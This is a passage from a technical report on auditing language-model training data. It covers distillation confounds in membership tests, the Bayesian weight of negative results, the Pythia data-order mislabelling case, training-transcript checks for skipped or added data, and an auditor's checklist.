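A positive membership test on a student is evidence that the disputed text influenced the student somehow. The developer may have trained the student on the text, or the student may have been distilled from a teacher that was trained on it. Cui and colleagues don't distinguish between these cases, because they count all of the teacher's training data as the student's too. That may be reasonable in a study of privacy, where a leak is harmful whether it is direct or comes through a teacher. In an audit, it would make a developer's honest declaration of the student's training data count as false if it left out the teacher's data.

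Suppose a small company trains a model on public-domain books and on answers from a larger model, and discloses both sources. The larger model's developer had trained it on a newspaper's archive. The newspaper tests the small model with well-matched articles, gets a tiny p-value, and accuses the company of using the archive, although the company never had a copy.

More data would make this mistake more likely. If the inherited effect is 0.16 standard deviations, as in the earlier illustration, it acts like a mismatch of that size between suspect and comparison texts. A test for direct training at the 5% level would then give a false positive 48% of the time with 100 pairs, and almost always with 1,000. Canaries do not remove the problem, because their guarantee covers only models that did not learn from the canary by any route, which excludes a student that learned it from its teacher.

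An auditor should therefore find out whether the model is a student before interpreting the result. Providers must report training on other models' outputs in the EU summary. If the developer doesn't disclose a teacher, statistical tests may help identify one. A preliminary study, *Poster* (2026), trains two groups of comparison models on the same questions, one with the teacher's answers and one with independent reference answers. It then tests which group the suspect model resembles more, while controlling the false-positive rate.

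*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) ranks several candidate teachers on each of many prompts. With five equally plausible candidates and 200 prompts, a given candidate would come first about 40 times by luck, so 60 first places would be strong evidence for that candidate. The method names a teacher only if two separate sets of prompts point to the same one, which helps avoid confusing models from the same family. Even a correct identification shows only that inheritance was possible, because the developer could also have trained on the archive.

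Testing the teacher on the same texts can help show whether the student inherited the trace or was trained on the texts directly. If a sensitive test finds no trace in the teacher, the student is very unlikely to have inherited one. If the trace is much stronger in the student than in the teacher, direct training is the more likely explanation, since Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed weaker membership signals in students than in their teachers.

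The best comparison would be a second student, distilled from the same teacher in the same way but without the disputed texts. Both students would inherit the same kind of trace from the teacher, so most of it would cancel when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. Any remaining difference would be evidence of direct training. The auditor would need access to the teacher and to the rest of the distillation data, so the developer would normally have to help.

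With hard distillation, the auditor can also search the text that the teacher generated, if the developer kept it. That text may include a page of a novel that the teacher reproduced. The student would then have trained on the novel's wording, even though the developer truthfully listed the source as another model's outputs and never had a copy of the book.

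## Confirming or refuting a declared corpus

Tests on a finished model can show that a developer used a collection of texts, so they can refute a false denial. They give much weaker support to an honest denial, and they can't show that a developer used nothing beyond what it declared. An auditor also needs some of the developer's records to link a model to a particular training run.

### Confirming use

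When a developer says it trained on a particular collection of documents, the best test relies on a random choice that the auditor makes before training. The auditor can hide fresh canaries throughout the collection or hold back a random sample of its documents. The developer has to accept the collection in this form and later give the auditor the weights or token probabilities. The developer can help a great deal by also training a reference model without the collection. With such a reference, the OLMo 2 experiment needed only 13 matched pairs at the 5% level, and Banaei and colleagues cut this to seven by dividing each document's ratio by its token-level noise.

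A positive result shows that the model learned from at least part of the collection, directly or through a teacher, but not that the developer used all of it. Suppose a regulator requires training on a set of safety documents, and the developer uses only a tenth of them. The standardized effect falls from 0.71 to about 0.07, but with 10,000 pairs the test statistic is still about 7, which looks like overwhelming proof of compliance. The auditor therefore has to check the effect size as well as the p-value, and compare the effect size with that for similar documents the developer certainly trained on.

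A negative result counts against the developer only if the test would probably have detected the collection. The auditor should therefore test the collection as a whole. Niu and colleagues point out that testing documents one by one, with a threshold strict enough to account for the number of tests, can miss weak evidence spread across the entire collection.

### Testing a denial

By the time a developer denies using certain texts, it is usually too late to plant a canary. The best evidence then is a random string or watermark that the texts already contained. If they contained neither, the auditor can try to extract long passages that hardly anyone quotes, or run a collection test with well-matched pairs. A positive result refutes the denial once the auditor has ruled out copies on other sites and a teacher model that used the texts.

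A negative result is harder to interpret, as a calculation with odds shows. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the developer used the texts after seeing a test result:

$$\frac{P(\text{used}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{not used}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{not used})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{used})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{not used})}$$

The result multiplies the odds by the last fraction. For a collection test with 80% power and a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.01 = 80, and a negative result by 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2. The table compares this with tests of single documents in the OLMo 2 experiment, all at a 1% false-positive rate and with the twin as reference.

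| Test | Share detected | Positive result multiplies odds by | Negative result multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 80% | 80 | 0.20 |
| One document, plain ratio | 3.8% | 3.8 | 0.97 |
| One document, standardized ratio | 8.8% | 8.8 | 0.92 |
| One StackExchange post, plain ratio with its own threshold | 52% | 52 | 0.48 |

If an auditor starts with even odds, a positive result from the collection test raises them to 80 to 1, or a 98.8% probability that the developer used the collection. After a negative result, the probability is still 17%. For a typical single document, a negative result barely changes the odds. Even with a threshold strict enough to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the plain ratio detects only 0.19% of members, so a positive result less than doubles the odds.

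The imbalance for collections seems easy to fix by testing more texts. With the twin as reference, 20 pairs give 80% power at the 1% level, and 42 pairs give 98.8%, which is enough for a negative result to divide the odds by 80.

But these figures assume that the developer used every text in the collection. If it used only a quarter of them, the test with 20 pairs has a power of about 6%, and a negative result multiplies the odds by 0.95. The auditor would then need more than 660 pairs to divide the odds by 80. The developer might also have removed duplicates, or used the texts so early that later training overwrote most of the trace. A negative result therefore rules out only the kinds of use that the test could have detected, though a positive result is convincing without any assumption about how much the developer used.

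The factor of 80 also depends on the false-positive rate really being 1%. If the model predicts text in the suspect texts' domain slightly better than text in the comparison texts' domain, the true rate could be 20%. The same mismatch would raise the power to 99%, but a positive result would then multiply the odds by only 5.

An honest developer can make a negative result more persuasive by naming a similar collection that it did use, at about the same stage of training. The auditor runs the same test on both. If the test detects the declared collection but not the disputed one, the negative result is much less likely to be due to the test's lack of sensitivity.

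### Why nobody can test for "nothing else"

No number of negative results can confirm the claim "We used nothing else," because an auditor can only test for data they think of. One sound positive result is enough to refute the claim. However, running many tests also produces false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, testing 1,000 unused collections would flag about ten.

Marking the permitted data doesn't show whether a developer also used other data. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a public trust that would license training data to developers on condition that they use no other data. The trust would hide secret input–output pairs in its data and later check whether the model reproduces them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could add its own data and the model would still reproduce the pairs. They suggest also checking whether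 the model performs about as well as expected for the amount of data the developer requested. That might reveal a very large undeclared corpus, but a developer could attribute a somewhat better model to better methods.

The other approach is to account for computing power instead of data, as Baker and colleagues propose for agreements between states. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips did, so that inspectors can check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

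Measuring power use limits how much undeclared training a developer can do, but provides little information about the content of that training. A novel of 100,000 tokens makes up less than one hundred-millionth of a 15-trillion-token training run, so no measurement of power use could reveal it. The developer could also replace some declared text with undeclared text without using extra computing power. To learn more, the auditor needs a record of the training itself.

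### Matching a model to a run: the Pythia case

The data-order test is the best test of a claim that a model came from a particular training run. It checks whether the model tends to assign higher likelihoods to texts used later in the run. The developer must supply at least part of the data order and, ideally, have committed to it before training. A very low p-value shows that the model carries a trace of that order. A high p-value may mean that the declaration is false, that the auditor scored too few texts, or that later training damaged the model.

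This test has contradicted a published declaration. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models in two versions, one trained on the Pile and one on a copy of the Pile with duplicate documents removed, and published the order of the training data for both. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 13 of these models, using 100,000 texts of 64 tokens each. Twelve matched the order of their declared corpus, with p-values of $10^{-12}$ or less, but pythia-2.8b-deduped did not. The table gives its p-values along with those of two closely related models.

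| Published model | p-value against the order of the full Pile | p-value against the deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.8b | $5\times10^{-62}$ | 0.35 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped, earlier release | 0.73 | $3\times10^{-79}$ |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped, later release | $1\times10^{-60}$ | 0.91 |

The later release shows no trace of the data order given in its documentation, but a clear trace of the other order. With 100,000 texts, a p-value of $10^{-60}$ corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05, but chance can't plausibly explain a correlation of that size across so many texts. The researchers report 48 comparisons between these models and the data orders, and multiplying the p-value by 48 to correct for them still leaves it below $10^{-58}$. They conclude that the model was probably trained on the full Pile and mislabelled.

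The p-value of 0.91 would not have refuted the label by itself. The case is strong because of the match with the other order, and because the earlier release shows that the test can detect the deduplicated order in a model of this size.

An ordinary membership test would almost certainly have missed the error. The documents in the deduplicated corpus also appear in the full Pile, so a model trained on either version would test positive for them. The error matters because researchers often use this model to study how language models learn. Anyone who used it to measure the effect of removing duplicates would have been comparing two models trained on the same data.

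The result doesn't show how the error happened, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate. The later release could be a second copy of pythia-2.8b or the product of a separate run. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because EleutherAI used the same data order for several models, and those with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights all match it. A low p-value therefore identifies the data order, but it identifies the run only if no other run used that order.

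*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers record the source and licence of each part of a corpus, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the exact version of each dataset used in training. These records let the developer trace every released model to a specific mixture of data.

### What a training transcript adds

A full training transcript lets the auditor examine the model while it was learning, when the traces of its data were freshest. Choi and colleagues divide the training data into segments, with a checkpoint saved after each one. For a text $d$ in segment $i$, they measure how much its memorization $\mathcal{M}$ (in their milder sense, the average held-out loss minus the text's own loss) jumps during that segment:

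$$\Delta(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

Here $W_i$ is the checkpoint saved after segment $i$. The jump is the rise in the text's log-likelihood minus the average rise for held-out texts. If the developer trained on the text during that segment, the jump should usually be large.

This gives a simple test of the declared order. The auditor takes texts drawn from the whole training set, finds their median jump during a segment, and counts how many of the segment's own texts exceed that median. If the declared order is false, each text has an even chance of exceeding it. If 600 of 1,000 texts do, the p-value is about $10^{-10}$.

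The same jumps can limit how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The auditor chooses a cut-off near the bottom of the range of jumps for held-out texts, and calculates the share of texts below it in the segment ($F_{\text{seg}}$) and among the held-out texts ($F_{\text{val}}$). Suppose the developer secretly skipped a share $\kappa$ of the segment. The skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so

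$$F_{\text{seg}} = (1-\kappa)F_{\text{used}} + \kappa F_{\text{val}} \ge \kappa F_{\text{val}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \kappa \le \frac{F_{\text{seg}}}{F_{\text{val}}}$$

where $F_{\text{used}}$ is the share below the cut-off among texts the developer did use. If 2% of the segment's texts and 10% of the held-out texts fall below the cut-off, the developer skipped at most 20% of the segment. Had it skipped half, at least 5% of the segment's texts would have fallen below. The true share could also be zero, because some texts have small jumps even when the developer trained on them.

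The 20% figure is an estimate, and with 5,000 sampled texts in each group, chance alone would typically move it by about two percentage points. A more serious problem arises if the skipped texts closely resemble others in the same segment, because the skipped texts' scores would then jump too and the bound would be too low.

In experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, Choi and colleagues skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. The bound, computed using 1% of the training data, consistently separated honest segments from those with even a small share missing. It was also tight for honest training of Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but too loose to be useful for one with 70 million. For the 1-billion-weight model, an honest segment's bound was only about 5% even with 5,000 training steps between checkpoints, so the developer doesn't have to save checkpoints very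 often.

The researchers also simulated other kinds of false transcript:

| What the developer does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | An unusually large change in the weights, and no memorization of segments from before the join |
| Invents checkpoints by averaging two real ones | No jump in memorization where the declared data should have caused one |
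| Skips declared data | A higher bound on the skipped share |
| Adds undeclared data | Nothing unusual in the memorization tests, but different weights when the auditor retrains the segment |

The last row is the most important for the claim "We used nothing else". The memorization tests fail there because the auditor has no undeclared texts to score. Retraining works better, and it detected a GPT-2 segment to which researchers had added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more text from GitHub. These additions also caused a visible spike in how far the weights moved, which an auditor can use to choose segments to retrain. A developer could hide the spike by skipping as much declared data as it adds, but the test for skipped data might then detect the omission.

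Testing a 1% sample of the data takes about 1.3% of the computing used in the original training run. The auditor runs roughly four loss calculations per sampled text, counting those on comparison texts, and each takes about a third as much computing as training on the text. A Pythia run with 144 saved checkpoints has 143 segments, so retraining five chosen at random takes about another 3.5% of the original run's computing. If the developer altered half of the segments, the auditor has a 97% chance of catching at least one. If it altered only one and left no spike, the chance is 3.5%.

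Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't address small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. The auditor needs hardware that can reproduce the training closely, and the developer has to reveal its data, code and weights. A developer can also forge a transcript, sometimes with less computing than honest training takes (*SciCheck*, 2026). As a remedy, Choi and colleagues propose making developers commit to the data order before training.

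Liu and Sharma (2026) found that Choi and colleagues' memorization tests can't reliably detect added data. In *Training Witnesses*, they describe a system meant to detect it. The system records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, together with hashes of the data for that step. It then replays a random sample of steps to check that the declared data produce the recorded change. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it detected added, skipped and substituted data, and it increased training time by at most 19% for the largest model.

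Checks of this record can still miss a small falsification. If the system replays 1% of steps, it has more than a 99% chance of catching at least one of 500 falsified steps, but only about a 1% chance of catching a single one, and one step of a large training run can include an entire novel. The recording software also runs on the developer's own machines, and the practical version assumes that the developer can't forge or modify it. These records could make it believable that the developer used no other large body of data, but they would not rule out one extra book.

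### A checklist for an audit

The following order suits a model whose developer may have rearranged the weights, fine-tuned the model and quantized it:

1. Write down exactly which claim is under test. Ask the developer for the dataset versions, the stage at which it used each one, the text format and any later fine-tuning or quantization. Ask whether it trained the model on another model's outputs, since a student can inherit traces of data it never processed.

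2. Have the developer commit to the model before it learns which texts the audit will use, for example by filing a hash of the weights. If the weights must stay secret, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a committed model really produced the reported scores. Such a proof says nothing about how the developer trained the model.

3. Get the full weights if possible, or otherwise the probability of every token in a supplied text. Rely on tests that use only the outputs, because rearranging the weights can distort tests based on gradients or neuron activations.

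4. Ask for the least altered version of the model, preferably the base model before post-training and quantization. Then check that the released model comes from it. If the developer only rearranged the weights, the two will have different hashes but should give the same token probabilities, apart from rounding error, on inputs that the auditor keeps secret. If the developer also quantized the model, apply the declared method to the supplied version and expect a close match instead of an exact one. After fine-tuning, use the data-order test.

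5. Choose the comparison texts. Random strings already in the data are best, followed by a random sample that the developer never used, and then by matched pairs from the same source. Combine passages from one document into a single score. Search the web and the declared corpus for near-copies of the disputed texts.

6. Work out how many pairs the test needs. With only an earlier published checkpoint as reference, 80% power at the 1% level takes about 140 pairs in the OLMo 2 experiment. If post-training weakens the signal as much as it did there, the number rises to about 235, and if quantization noise then doubles the variance, to about 470. Nobody seems to have measured all these losses together, so treat this as a rough starting point. Quantize the reference model in the same way as the audited one.

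7. Fix the threshold and the list of tests in advance. Try the whole procedure on similar texts that the model can't have trained on, to look for false positives, and on declared texts of the same kind, to make sure that it can detect real use.

8. Run the tests on the disputed texts, and allow for the number of tests when judging the p-values. With access to the weights, calculate the probabilities of long passages even if the model refuses to recite them. If the developer may have tried to remove the texts by unlearning, quantize the model to 4 bits and try extraction again.

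9. If a test is positive, look for other explanations before accusing anyone. Test any teacher model on the same texts, check whether other sites quoted them, and repeat the test with a different set of comparison texts.

10. If a test is negative, report the smallest share of the collection that it would probably have detected. "We would probably have noticed if the developer had used a quarter of these articles" is a finding that others can check, while "The developer did not use these articles" goes further than the evidence.

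11. For the claim that the developer used nothing else, ask for the training transcript and an account of the computing power. Check the transcript against the undisguised checkpoint, because a rearranged copy will fail the retraining comparison. If the developer can't supply these records, report that claim as untested.
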